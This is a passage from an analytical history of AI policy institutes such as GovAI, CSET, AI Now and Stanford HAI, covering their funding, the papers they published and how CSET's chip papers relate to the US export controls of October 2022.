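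Overlap between the institutes also makes the field look larger than it was. GovAI reported Toner's 2019 testimony on China among its own public work, though she then worked at CSET. It listed Zwetsloot's CSET papers and Brundage's OpenAI posts as publications by its affiliates. It labelled the papers honestly, but adding up each institute's staff and output would count some people and papers twice.

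### Belief and influence

The careers of an institute's staff don't always show what they believe. Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, told ChinaTalk in 2025 that she comes from the AI safety community. But most of the team she leads at CSET, which began with Open Philanthropy's money, doesn't share that community's outlook. She said that most of them are not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AI with general, human-level abilities is coming soon and will change everything. She was describing the staff of 2025, but the founders who came from the CIA and the Pentagon were probably no more longtermist.

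A former employee's government post is similarly weak evidence of influence. In 2019 Toner used Robert Caro's account of the Cuban Missile Crisis to explain how a single adviser might matter. She said Bobby Kennedy influenced the decisions because he thought more about civilians than the others in the room did. She expected that people who cared about good outcomes and understood AI could nudge policy similarly, without a detailed long-term plan. A CV doesn't show this kind of influence. Historians can compare Kennedy's reputation with recordings of the White House meetings, but nothing comparable is public for the CSET staff who later joined the government.

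## Publications: what the institutes studied

Publications show more directly than careers or grant titles what the new money and staff time went into. GovAI's annual report for 2018 and the next two list 59 written works by the centre's staff and their co-authors. Some studies appear twice, for example as an academic article and then as a magazine summary. Counting each study once leaves 48. This count excludes talks, interviews, newsletters and the separate lists of affiliates' publications.

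The time horizon of each work comes from GovAI's summary or, if that is too short, from the work's title or stated scope. Works on "advanced future AI" cover AI that could transform society or outperform people at most tasks, including forecasts of when it will arrive. Works on "present policy" cover existing systems, the current conduct of governments and companies, or technology likely within about five years. A third group of works covers both periods or addresses a general question that could apply to either.

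Ten of the 48 works are not mainly about AI. The other 38 divide as follows:

| Subject | Advanced future AI | Present policy | Both or undated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, institutions and company conduct | 3 | 8 | 3 | 14 |
| Security, China and misuse | 0 | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| AI progress and its effects | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| The field's own priorities and concepts | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Public opinion | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
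| Technical research | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 17 | 12 | 38 |

Only nine works, about a quarter, deal purely with advanced future AI, and none of these is about security or China. Even if all twelve works in the third group also dealt purely with it, the share would be 55%, which is low for a centre whose 2018 research agenda concentrated on extreme risks. Most of the people who wrote the one technical work, on how to build machines that cooperate, worked at DeepMind.

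Eight of the ten works on other subjects first appear in GovAI's report for 2020. Dafoe and other political scientists wrote about coercion between states, and about whether giving women the vote makes countries more peaceful. These papers look like ordinary international relations research. Without GovAI, these researchers would probably have continued this work rather than trained as alignment researchers.

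Two of the works on AI are hard to place. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) counts as present policy because it considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. But many of its contributors worked at institutes concerned with much more advanced AI. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) also counts as present policy because it studied the Chinese government's plans at the time. Yet *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, a later overview on the EA Forum, cites research on China's industrial policy as an example of longtermist "strategy research", which aims to find out what goals the field should pursue. Coding by motive would therefore move some works from the second column to the first.

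All eight CSET papers in a sample from 2019 and 2020 count as present policy under the same rule. Seven concern the AI or chip workforce, including *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce* (Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold, 2019), and the eighth is about data for military AI. The sample draws heavily on one research team, and CSET had published more than 120 reports by August 2021, so the proportions may not hold for the rest.

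The EA Forum overview describes CSET's work as mostly policy development, advocacy, and research on plans for reaching known goals. CSET might dispute the word "advocacy", since its funding policy rules out lobbying for specific actions. A reader commented that very few people at CSET worked on these issues from a longtermist point of view. That fits the careers of its staff and suggests that classifying CSET's papers by motive would change little.

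### Misuse and structural risk

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017. The participants were experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counter-terrorism. The report's 26 authors included staff of OpenAI, Cambridge University, CNAS and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

Brundage and colleagues predicted that AI would make existing attacks cheaper and so more common, make new kinds of attack possible, and make attacks more precise and harder to trace. Their clearest example is spear phishing, in which a criminal studies a victim and writes a message to deceive that one person. Ordinarily the criminal has to choose between sending a few convincing messages and a million crude ones. Software that can research victims and write to them lets the criminal send convincing messages in large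 numbers.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gave examples of threats to physical and political security, such as swarms of small drones that no human team could steer, and fake videos. It recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, that AI researchers take the possible misuse of their work seriously, that the field borrow methods from computer security, and that more kinds of expert join the discussion. It left open whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the long run. It drew on technical trends, illustrative scenarios and expert judgement, which are better for showing what attackers might do than for predicting how often they will do it.

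Several technical researchers helped with the report, but it probably took little of their time. The report lists its authors in order of contribution, with Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford fourteenth, Owain Evans twenty-second and Dario Amodei last.

Dangers that arise without anyone intending harm, such as rivals cutting corners on safety to get ahead, were deliberately left out of the report. A year later, Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote about these dangers in an article for Lawfare, a website on law and national security. According to GovAI's summary, they argued that people in AI safety usually divided risks into accidents, where a system does something its makers did not intend, and misuse, where somebody uses it to do harm. They added structural risk, which they thought was perhaps more important than either.

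Structural risk runs in two directions. In one, AI can change political, social or economic conditions in ways that pressure even competent, well-intentioned people to make dangerous choices. Suppose a country develops software that can locate a rival's hidden nuclear missiles. The software works correctly and nobody has fired anything, but the rival fears losing its missiles in a surprise attack and prepares to launch them at shorter notice, which makes a false alarm more likely to start a war.

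Existing conditions can also cause what looks like an ordinary accident or case of misuse. If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, engineers may find a fault in its vision system. A social scientist would also ask why the company released the car before finding the fault, and might learn that investors had demanded a launch that year.

This idea gave political scientists, economists and lawyers a subject of their own. In the missile example, a perfect solution to the alignment problem would not help, because the software already does what its users want. Studying why governments panic also doesn't require knowing how to train a neural network, so it became easier to add people to the field without taking them from technical research.

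Almost any disaster has some structural cause, which weakens the category. A researcher who looks for commercial or military pressure behind an accident will usually find it, so calling the accident structural does not by itself show that changing the structure would have prevented it. It is also unclear how anyone could test the claim that structural risks matter more than the other two.

### How attack and defence change with investment

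In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe studied one such structural question, whether the attacker or the defender gains when both sides in a conflict invest more. Some scholars had described the offense-defense balance as a fixed ratio. If an attacker needs $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1, which implies that $6 million is just enough to defeat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe pointed out that the ratio may change as spending grows.

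They let F(A, D) stand for the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D. For any chosen level of success S, they measured how easy an attack is by dividing the defender's investment by the smallest investment the attacker needs:

R(D) = D ÷ min{A : F(A, D) = S}

In the case above, R is 1/3. If the defender doubles spending to $2 million and the attacker needs $8 million, R falls to 1/4, so growth has favoured defence.

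Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrated this with a wall. An army can walk around a wall that covers half a border, so building the second half helps the defender much more than building the first. They compared this to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that did not extend along the Belgian border, partly for lack of money. They thought the German invasion of 1940 might well have been harder if both sides had had twice the resources.

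They then modelled ground invasions and cyberattacks. In both, extra investment helps the attacker when spending is low and the defender when it is high. At first the attacker gets better at finding gaps in the defence, but as spending grows, the defender closes nearly all of them.

A simplified case with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A program has ten hidden flaws. The attacker and the defender search for them independently with equal resources, so each has the same chance, *p*, of finding any particular flaw. The attacker can only use flaws that the defender has missed, and the expected number of these is:

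10 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

| Chance of finding each flaw | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 50% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 0.9 |
| 99% | 0.1 |

As both sides' search tools improve, the attacker's opportunities almost triple at first and then nearly disappear. This matters for AI because, as Garfinkel and Dafoe argued, progress in AI and robotics will in effect multiply the software flaws people can find and the weapons they can deploy. They thought defence against drone swarms might follow the same pattern, but missile defence probably would not.

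The hypothetical case assumes that a defender who finds a flaw can fix it everywhere at once. In practice, many people are slow to install updates, so attackers may keep their advantage for longer. The article offers a way of thinking about new weapons rather than a forecast, and none of it depends on machines with human-level intelligence.

### China's AI and an index of national potential

Jeffrey Ding based *Deciphering China's AI Dream* on his own translations of Chinese policy documents, statistics on the Chinese and American AI industries, and conversations with people who had advised Chinese companies and institutions. He argued against four common beliefs: that China's AI planning began with the national plan of July 2017, that the central government controlled it all, that China was winning an AI arms race, and that hardly anyone in China discussed AI ethics or safety. He countered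 the last belief by citing a book from the research institute of the technology company Tencent that discussed the Asilomar principles and called for strong regulation.

To test the third belief, Ding built an index of each country's AI potential from 0 to 100, where 100 would mean complete control of the technology. He divided AI development into four drivers and estimated each country's share of the world total, in per cent:

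| Driver | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial AI sector | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Average | 17 | 33 |

China's score was therefore about half of America's. Some people thought China would win anyway because it had more data, so Ding calculated how important data would have to be for the scores to match. He put it at more than four times as important as each of the other drivers. His own figures imply a slightly higher number. If *w* is the weight of data and the other drivers each have a weight of 1, the scores are equal when:

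20*w* + 48.5 = 5.5*w* + 124.6

This gives a *w* of about 5.2, which makes the case for China's lead weaker than Ding's wording suggests.

Ding called the index a first estimate and warned against relying on the exact scores. He measured data by the number of mobile phone users, which does not capture what the data contain or who can use them. The commercial figure is also unstable, as China received 48% of the world's equity funding for AI startups in 2017 but 11.3% in 2016. Using the 2016 figure would reduce China's overall score from 17 to 14.

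In a later essay, *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding argued that commentators usually focus too much on which country invents new technology and too little on how widely each country adopts it. His 2018 index mostly measures the capacity to produce AI, so it leaves out much of what he came to consider important.

### What Americans thought

Zhang and Dafoe (2019) wanted to know what the public thought about AI before politicians had to respond to it. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for GovAI between 6 and 14 June 2018. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis plan in advance, weighted the answers to represent the adult population, and later published the data.

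After reading a short explanation of AI, 41% of respondents supported developing it and 22% opposed it. Support was 58% among people with computer science or programming experience and 31% among those without. Of all respondents, 82% thought that robots or AI needed careful management. When Zhang and Dafoe combined respondents' ratings of each problem's importance and its likelihood within ten years, surveillance, fake content online, cyberattacks and data privacy ranked highest.

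Half the respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop and manage AI, 49% had the same confidence in the American military, and Facebook ranked last. The difference between university researchers and the military is within the margin of error, which is at least two percentage points for a sample of 2,000.

The survey also covered "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The median respondent thought there was a 54% chance of this by 2028. More people expected it to be harmful (34%) than beneficial (26%), and 12% expected an extremely bad outcome, possibly human extinction.

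In an experiment within the survey, reading about the risks of an arms race with China slightly reduced respondents' support for spending more on military AI. A message about AI's threat to humanity had no detectable effect on their policy preferences. This was probably the least encouraging result for longtermists who hoped to win public support, though it came from one message in one survey. Zhang and Dafoe called their results more suggestive than conclusive. Many respondents had probably thought little about AI before answering, so their views could easily have changed when AI became daily news in 2023.

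### CSET on foreign graduates

*Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States*, which Zwetsloot wrote for CSET with James Dunham, Zachary Arnold and Tina Huang in 2019, has a much more practical purpose. CSET's staff wanted to know whether foreign students were taking their skills home, so they collected career data on 2,000 recent AI PhD graduates of American universities, analysed 43,000 immigration records and used several surveys.

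About 90% of foreign PhD graduates in AI took a job in the United States, and more than 80% stayed for at least five years. That five-year rate was above 90% for students from China, India, Iran and Taiwan, and about 75% for Europeans. Fewer than one in five of those who left went to China, which is fewer than four of every 100 foreign graduates. CSET found no sign that these rates had fallen recently.

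The report warned that immigration rules could change this. It cited an estimate that an Indian graduate with an AI PhD would have to wait about 50 years for permanent residence. CSET offered Congress and the government several options:

- give a legal basis to the programme that lets foreign students work after graduating
- create a visa for entrepreneurs
- remove the numerical limits on permanent residence for graduates whose skills are in demand
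- deal with theft of technology through better information and coordination with allies, instead of broad bans on foreign students

The evidence is strong for PhD graduates, but American universities awarded foreign students only about 3,000 AI-related PhDs a year, compared with 44,000 master's degrees. No government survey tracked the careers of the master's graduates, and CSET recommended collecting this data. Its later surveys, including *Career Preferences of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020), again focused on people with PhDs.

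A follow-up by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) offers some support for the result. Of 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did six years later, and ten had left for Chinese companies or universities. This was a different group, since everyone in it already had a research post in the United States.

In a study, CSET presented skilled immigrants as a way for America to "remain the global leader in AI". This is hard to reconcile with Open Philanthropy's doubts about pursuing superiority. The study might still have served the donor's purpose by discouraging hostile measures against Chinese students, but nobody could infer a longtermist motive from its contents.

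### Technical and governance papers compared

If policy work took researchers away from alignment, the number of technical papers might fall as the number of governance papers rose. The best count for the period comes from Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel (2020), who built a bibliographic database of research on the safety of transformative AI. They tried to include every formal paper published since 2016 by 17 organisations interested in the subject, and found about 360. They divided these into "technical safety", which concerns the design and understanding of AI systems, and "meta safety", which includes governance, forecasting and strategy.

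Riedel and Deibel counted 73 technical papers from the organisations in 2019 and 50 in 2020, a fall of 32%. Meta safety papers showed no such fall. The drop affected the largest technical contributors, including DeepMind, OpenAI and FHI. Riedel and Deibel considered a real shift towards governance as one explanation, but did not think their data were strong evidence for it.

Their caution is reasonable. When they added technical papers from outside the 17 organisations, the fall was much smaller, from 92 to 82. When they included blog posts, the count rose from 125 to 161. They had also found many papers through older reviews, which could not list the newest work, but this does not explain why only the technical count fell. The pandemic does not explain it either, because the number of conference papers on meta safety rose that year.

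Whether GovAI's output on AI grew or shrank from 2019 to 2020 depends on how its papers are dated. Its reports list 17 new works on AI for 2019 and 11 for 2020, but five of the 2019 works were papers for a conference in February 2020. Counting those five in the year of the conference changes the totals to 12 and 16.

The choice of papers caused disagreement too. Riedel and Deibel left out work that would probably have been written without any concern about transformative AI. A researcher objected that they had included one paper on making image recognition more reliable, with co-authors at DeepMind, but had missed a related paper by the same lead author with four times as many citations. Riedel replied that both kinds of paper were borderline cases for the database. Selecting papers by motive probably excluded much of CSET's work on immigration, so the figures cannot measure the growth of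 AI policy research in general.

MIRI, the alignment nonprofit with the largest share of Open Philanthropy's technical grants, is almost absent from the 2020 figures because it no longer published its research by default. Comparing the two fields by papers per dollar would therefore make technical research look far less productive than it may have been.

### Work that nobody published

The published record of governance research is incomplete too. *Advanced AI Governance*, a later literature review, estimates that it covers no more than about 70% of the work on many questions, because a significant part of the field's important research is unpublished. GovAI's unpublished work included Garfinkel's internal papers on AI risk. Publication counts also omit private advice, which can matter more than an article, particularly when the recipient controls a budget.

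Other public work does not fit the usual categories. Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese had more than 6,000 subscribers by the end of 2019, according to GovAI. Dafoe spoke at a hearing of the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence in 2018. GovAI and CNAS held a workshop on AI and international stability in January 2020. Jade Leung's doctoral thesis, on who controlled earlier technologies such as aerospace and cryptography, counts as one work, the same as a short opinion article.

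Unpublished papers would be especially useful for finding out whether governance work replaced technical work. A memo advising a donor to fund a policy institute over an alignment laboratory would be direct evidence that funding was redirected, but neither the adviser nor the donor would have had much reason to publish it.

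## Comparison cases: other AI policy institutes founded in the same years

Some research on AI policy would have grown even without Open Philanthropy's funding. Three institutes that opened at about the same time as GovAI and CSET, with different founders and donors, give an idea of what it might have looked like: the AI Now Institute at New York University (NYU), the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, and Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI).

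| Institute | Founder | Early funder | First public figure | Stated purpose | Early subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now (2017) | Kate Crawford, Meredith Whittaker | MacArthur and Ford foundations | $1.75 million in two grants | Study the social effects of AI | Bias, work, civil rights, critical infrastructure |
| GovAI (2018) | Allan Dafoe | Open Philanthropy, largely through FHI | $429,770 in 2018, plus a share of FHI's money | Help humanity manage the transition to advanced AI | Extreme risks, China, security, public opinion |
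| Ada Lovelace (2018) | Nuffield Foundation | Nuffield Foundation | £5 million over five years | Promote uses of data and AI that deserve public trust | Data ethics, effects on different social groups |
| CSET (2019) | Jason Matheny | Open Philanthropy | $55 million over five years | Advise on security and new technology | AI workforce, chips, China |
| Stanford HAI (2019) | Fei-Fei Li, John Etchemendy | Mostly gifts | $17.75 million income in its 2020 report | Improve the human condition through AI research, education, policy and practice | Health care, work, learning, bias, new AI methods |

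### AI Now

Crawford worked at Microsoft and Whittaker led a research group at Google when they launched AI Now in November 2017. *The field of AI research is about to get way bigger* (Gershgorn, 2017) reported that day that almost nobody was studying questions such as whether algorithms used in criminal justice discriminate against people of colour. Crawford's examples in NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches* included access to insurance, security checks on air travellers and decisions about releasing prisoners. The American Civil Liberties Union was an early partner.

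AI Now's funding started small. MacArthur Foundation's *New York University* lists $25,000 for a symposium in 2016 and $10,000 for another in July 2017, followed by $1.5 million in general support over four years and three months. Ford Foundation's *New York University* lists another $250,000 for one position guiding research on civil rights. Over their terms, the two larger grants averaged about $450,000 a year in total, while CSET's founding grant averaged roughly 25 times as much. AI Now may have had other income, so the real gap was probably smaller.

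MacArthur also paid $15,000 in 2018 and $40,000 in 2019 for workshops on how to challenge algorithmic decisions in court. Open Philanthropy rarely funded anything so close to advocacy because it was unsure whether such work would do good or harm. That uncertainty is less of an obstacle for a lawyer whose client has lost benefits because of a faulty program, since the lawyer can work out whether the decision was lawful without predicting how AI will develop over the next thirty years.

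One of AI Now's four subjects was "critical infrastructure and safety", so the longtermists did not have the word "safety" to themselves.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute

The Nuffield Foundation, a British charity that mainly funds research on education, welfare and justice, announced its new institute in early 2018. It mentioned two recent events, Cambridge Analytica's alleged use of Facebook data and the first pedestrian death in a self-driving car crash. Neither can have been the original reason for the institute, because the foundation had already spent six months bringing together partners, including the Royal Society, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade association techUK.

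A better explanation is that Nuffield had already established a similar body, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, in 1991. The Council helped shape the rules for new work in biology and medicine, and Nuffield could apply the same model to data and AI without holding any view about machines that outperform humans.

Colette Bowe, a trustee, wanted the institute to hold discussions "before a critical incident". Open Philanthropy and Dafoe gave much the same reason for training experts early. Bowe's foundation even wanted research with a "longer-term perspective", though to help with matters of immediate public concern. Wanting to prepare for a crisis is therefore weak evidence that a donor is longtermist.

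### Stanford's institute

In the summer of 2016, Li, a computer scientist, proposed the institute to Etchemendy, a philosopher who was then Stanford's provost. According to their account, Stanford HAI's *Opening the Gate* (2019), she worried that nearly everyone building AI had a background in mathematics, computing or engineering, and she wanted historians, philosophers and social scientists to influence it too.

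Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence opened in March 2019, less than three weeks after Open Philanthropy announced CSET. It had 200 participating professors and had already funded about 55 research teams, according to Adams in *Stanford University launches the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. Higher Ed Dive, citing The Washington Post, said the university hoped to raise more than $1 billion.

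Stanford HAI's actual income was far lower. The *HAI 2020 Annual Report* (2021) lists $17.75 million, including $14.9 million in gifts. The gifts alone exceeded CSET's average of $11 million a year, so a new AI institute could become large without a longtermist donor.

Very little of this was policy money. Of the $9.83 million that the institute spent, $153,212 went to policy programmes and the dissemination of research:

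$153,212 ÷ $9,830,018 ≈ 1.6%

Stanford HAI spent thirteen times as much on partnerships, communications and engagement as on policy. The policy figure understates its policy research, because its research grants also paid for studies of law and regulation. But many of its first projects covered other subjects, such as intensive care, personalised learning and the links between AI and neuroscience. Between 2019 and early 2025, it awarded $45 million to Stanford professors in fields from robotics to education, according to its *2024 HAI Annual Report* (2025).

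One early project aimed to make machine-learning methods more robust and interpretable, which is close to some alignment research. Stanford's donors paid for technical and social research from the same fund, and there is no sign that either had to be cut to expand the other. Several of the institute's leaders were computer scientists, so it drew more heavily on technical people than GovAI or CSET did, though these leaders worked on computer vision, language and interface design.

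### Mixed cases

The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund started in January 2017 with $27 million. GeekWire reported that Reid Hoffman, a founder of LinkedIn, and the philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network each gave $10 million. The Knight Foundation gave $5 million, and the investor James Pallotta and the Hewlett Foundation each gave $1 million. Centres at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) anchored the fund. Harvard Law School described its mission as research that advances AI for the public interest. The first $7.6 million went to nine organisations for work on the media, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles, according to MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M*.

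The same fund helped pay for GovAI's survey of American opinion. GovAI reported that it had worked with Baobao Zhang, the survey's lead author, on a $250,000 grant from the fund. *Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe 2019) lists both the fund and Good Ventures as funders. The survey asked about data privacy and about machines that can do nearly all human work, so it suited both funders. Sorting research by donor would mean counting the survey twice or splitting it arbitrarily.

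GovAI also received $276,000 from the Future of Life Institute. With the survey grant, that makes $526,000, more than Open Philanthropy gave directly for Dafoe's group in 2018. This total is weaker evidence of GovAI's independence than it seems, because Open Philanthropy was also funding the institute that housed it.

Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence had links to this circle, as did the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Cambridge staff co-wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* with GovAI's researchers. The Leverhulme Trust, a general research charity, funded the Leverhulme Centre and was among the funders GovAI thanked in 2018. At CSET, a longtermist donor paid mostly for people who did not share its outlook. The Leverhulme Centre was closer to the reverse, since its funder was a general charity and its associates included people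 who studied human extinction elsewhere in the university.

The Legal Priorities Project, which began in 2020 and is now the Institute for Law and AI, was a smaller longtermist organisation. Its founders were lawyers who wanted legal scholars to give more attention to the long-run future. Its first research agenda, from 2021, covered synthetic biology and the design of institutions as well as AI. It addressed more threats than Dafoe's agenda but kept mainly to law. Lawyers who took up these subjects were not giving up alignment research to do so.

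It is hard to say which work belongs to the longtermist field. The later review *Advanced AI Governance*, which is on the institute's website, includes studies of present-day AI by people with no apparent interest in advanced systems, as long as the studies contain useful lessons, so work by AI Now or the Ada Lovelace Institute could qualify.

### Why they grew together

Several of these efforts began in 2016. Karnofsky announced Open Philanthropy's new priority that May, Dafoe's group started at Yale, AI Now's founders held their first symposium, and Li spoke to Etchemendy. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) lists nine groups concerned with the effects of AI that started between December 2014 and November 2017. Four of them started between August and November 2016: Russell's centre at Berkeley, the Partnership on AI, the Leverhulme Centre and the Algorithmic Justice League.

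Open Philanthropy had a large part in Russell's centre, but it can hardly explain the whole cluster. A more likely common cause is rapid progress in deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data. People with very different worries were reacting to this progress. In 2012 such a network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and in March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players at Go. Li and Etchemendy recalled that the development of AI was "suddenly, drastically accelerating" when they first talked. The *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017) attributed the faster spread of AI to three developments, the first of which was better algorithms.

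National AI strategies came too late to explain the beginnings in 2016. China published its plan in July 2017, and Belfield counted over 30 national and international strategies by early 2020. The strategies may well have helped the institutes grow, because governments that were writing them wanted advice. The Ada Lovelace Institute, for example, was meant to complement a new British government centre for data ethics.

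Technology workers also applied pressure, and they didn't need foundation funding to do it. In April 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a US defence department programme, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract. Belfield thought such campaigns succeeded partly because skilled AI workers were scarce and hard to replace.

### What the differences suggest

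None of the three comparison institutes focused mainly on military rivalry or on machines more capable than humans. Without longtermist money, research on bias, civil rights, work and data ethics would probably have grown much as it did. GovAI's research on advanced AI would have been harder to fund, and CSET would probably have been much smaller or never have opened.

The Hewlett Foundation's grant to CSET is the best indication of what other donors would have given for CSET's kind of work. It averaged $1 million a year, an eleventh of what Open Philanthropy provided. The comparison is uncertain, because Hewlett might have given more to a centre with no rich patron, or nothing to one that could not have hired Matheny. Congress created a commission on AI and national security in 2018, so official demand for such advice did not depend on Open Philanthropy.

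Five institutes are too few to separate the donor's effect from chance. Suppose that exactly two of the five concentrated on security or extreme risks, and that someone had assigned the two longtermist grants at random. There are ten ways to choose two institutes from five:

5! ÷ (2! × 3!) = 10

One of the ten possible choices matches the observed pattern exactly, so chance alone would produce a perfect match 10% of the time. Nobody assigned the grants at random, either. Matheny came from the intelligence services and would probably have founded a security-related institute whoever funded him. The comparison also omits centres that failed or never found a donor, as all five institutes survived and became well known.

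The institutes also influenced each other. Hoffman chaired Stanford's advisory council, Omidyar Network joined Nuffield's partnership, and Crawford spoke at Stanford's launch. The longtermists may have helped the others grow. Belfield noted that more than 8,000 people signed the open letter from the Puerto Rico conference, and that over a dozen sets of AI principles followed the ones from Asilomar. He treated ethics and safety researchers as one community, although the two groups later argued about which dangers deserved attention.

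This kind of influence distorts the comparison. Let *s* be the growth that an institute owes to shared causes, *d* the growth that a longtermist donor adds at the institutes it funds, and *k* the growth that longtermist activity causes elsewhere. Subtracting one group from the other gives:

(*s* + *d*) − (*s* + *k*) = *d* − *k*

Shared causes might bring 20 researchers to each of two institutes, while a donor adds 30 at the first and the donor's publicity brings 5 to the second. The first would then have 50 researchers and the second 25. Comparing them would suggest that the donor added 25 researchers, when the donor added 35 across both.

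The comparison can also exaggerate what the donor added to AI policy as a whole. GovAI and CSET hired political scientists, lawyers and data specialists, some of whom AI Now or Stanford might otherwise have hired. Stanford's institute, for instance, funded fellows at CISAC, the university's security centre. If longtermist salaries drew such people away, *k* is negative and the estimate is too high. These people would still have been redirected, but from other policy institutes rather than from alignment research.

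## Tracing influence on policy before 2023

Comparing institutes gives a rough idea of what longtermist money added to research on AI policy, but does not show whether any government acted differently as a result. Process tracing, a method from political science, suits that question better. An investigator follows one idea from a paper to a decision, looking for dated links such as a briefing, a new job or a phrase that reappears in a law, and then asks what would probably have happened without the paper.

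There is unusually good evidence of what influenced the Nunn–Lugar law of 1991, Muehlhauser's example of successful technology policy. Open Philanthropy quoted Nunn's recollection that Ash Carter's report had an "astounding effect". It also quoted an account, co-written by Carter, of how he came to help draft the bill. But according to that account, the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme, so some version of the law might have passed without the report.

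None of the AI cases has links this clear. Below, a link is "documented" if a record or a participant's account supports it, "plausible" if the dates and people fit but no such record is known, and "unsupported" if there is no good evidence for it or the evidence is against it.

### The chip controls of October 2022

If the institutes changed any major decision before 2023, it was probably the American government's decision to restrict exports to China of the most powerful computer chips and the machines that make them. The government imposed the restrictions on 7 October 2022. CSET's researchers had recommended controls on the machines since the centre's early days, and its founding director was working in the White House while officials planned the policy.

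CSET's *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, an early brief, identified photolithography equipment, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon, as the main choke point in China's chip supply. Only Dutch and Japanese companies sold the essential types. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, explained the reasoning in more detail. Equipment can make up 80% of the cost of a chip factory. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands had over 90% of the world market for it, and China made about 2%. If the three countries stopped selling, China could not build advanced factories or, eventually, keep its existing ones running. It would have to import advanced chips, and the exporters could then refuse to supply a weapons laboratory while still supplying a phone company.

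Khan and Flynn estimated that such controls would reduce China's share of world chipmaking capacity from 15.2% to 10.6%, or from 3% to 0.2% when advanced chips were given more weight. They still wanted democracies to sell China chips for peaceful commercial use, because a ban would send Chinese customers to Chinese factories.

*Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn 2020) had given an example of this danger two months earlier. When export controls stopped Intel from supplying processors for a Chinese supercomputer, China used its own instead. Within eighteen months the machine was the fastest in the world, and Chinese chipmakers had gained experience and hundreds of millions of dollars that would have gone to Intel. Flynn concluded that broad controls on AI chips would backfire unless governments first controlled the equipment used to make them.

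*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021), the longest of these papers, came out in January 2021. It recommended that America and its allies refuse licences for advanced chipmaking equipment by default, but broadly permit sales of chips to civilian buyers. Private Chinese customers were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, far more than the $15 billion a year China spent subsidising its own industry. A broad ban on chip sales would therefore deprive American companies of the revenue that kept them ahead.

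Khan also suggested a separate scheme for chips that can train the most advanced AI systems. Sellers would first report who was buying them and how many. Governments could then cut off military users and anyone whose unsafe AI development might push rivals to neglect safety too. Of the proposals in CSET's chip papers, this one comes closest to Open Philanthropy's original worries.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency responsible for the government's rule, summarised its nine measures in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Exporters now needed a licence to supply Chinese factories that made advanced chips, such as processors at the 16- or 14-nanometre level or below, and the bureau would normally refuse one if the factory had a Chinese owner. American citizens and residents needed a licence to help such factories.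 Under the bureau's full text, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), exporters also needed a licence to send the most powerful chips to any buyer in China, and the bureau said it would refuse most applications.

| Subject | CSET's papers | October 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chipmaking equipment | Refuse licences, ideally together with allies | Normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned advanced factories |
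| Powerful chips for military use | Refuse licences | Normally refuse licences |
| Powerful chips for civilian use | Broadly permit sales | Normally refuse licences |
| Chips made abroad with American technology | Control them narrowly, if allies won't cooperate | Control specified types |

The rule matches CSET's advice on equipment but contradicts it on civilian sales. It meets Flynn's condition, since the government restricted chips and equipment together, but Khan had argued against broad chip controls even where equipment controls were working. The official reasons also differ from the donor's. The bureau justified the rule by citing China's military modernisation, its weapons of mass destruction and its surveillance of citizens. It did not mention AI accidents or CSET in its announcement.

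The strongest link between the rule and CSET is CSET's former staff. Khan joined the staff of the National Security Council soon after Matheny moved to the White House. In *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, Alan Estevez, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, recalled a breakfast with Matheny and Tarun Chhabra, another White House official who had been a fellow at CSET. They told him they were planning something big and would need his help. The rule followed about six months later.

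Estevez's recollection is good evidence that Matheny helped plan the controls, but not of what he proposed. White House officials wanted to restrict more items than the Commerce Department did, according to the same article, and several former officials gave Chhabra much of the credit for getting the policy adopted. If the former CSET staff shared the White House's position, they wanted broader controls than their old colleagues had recommended in print.

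### What might have happened without CSET

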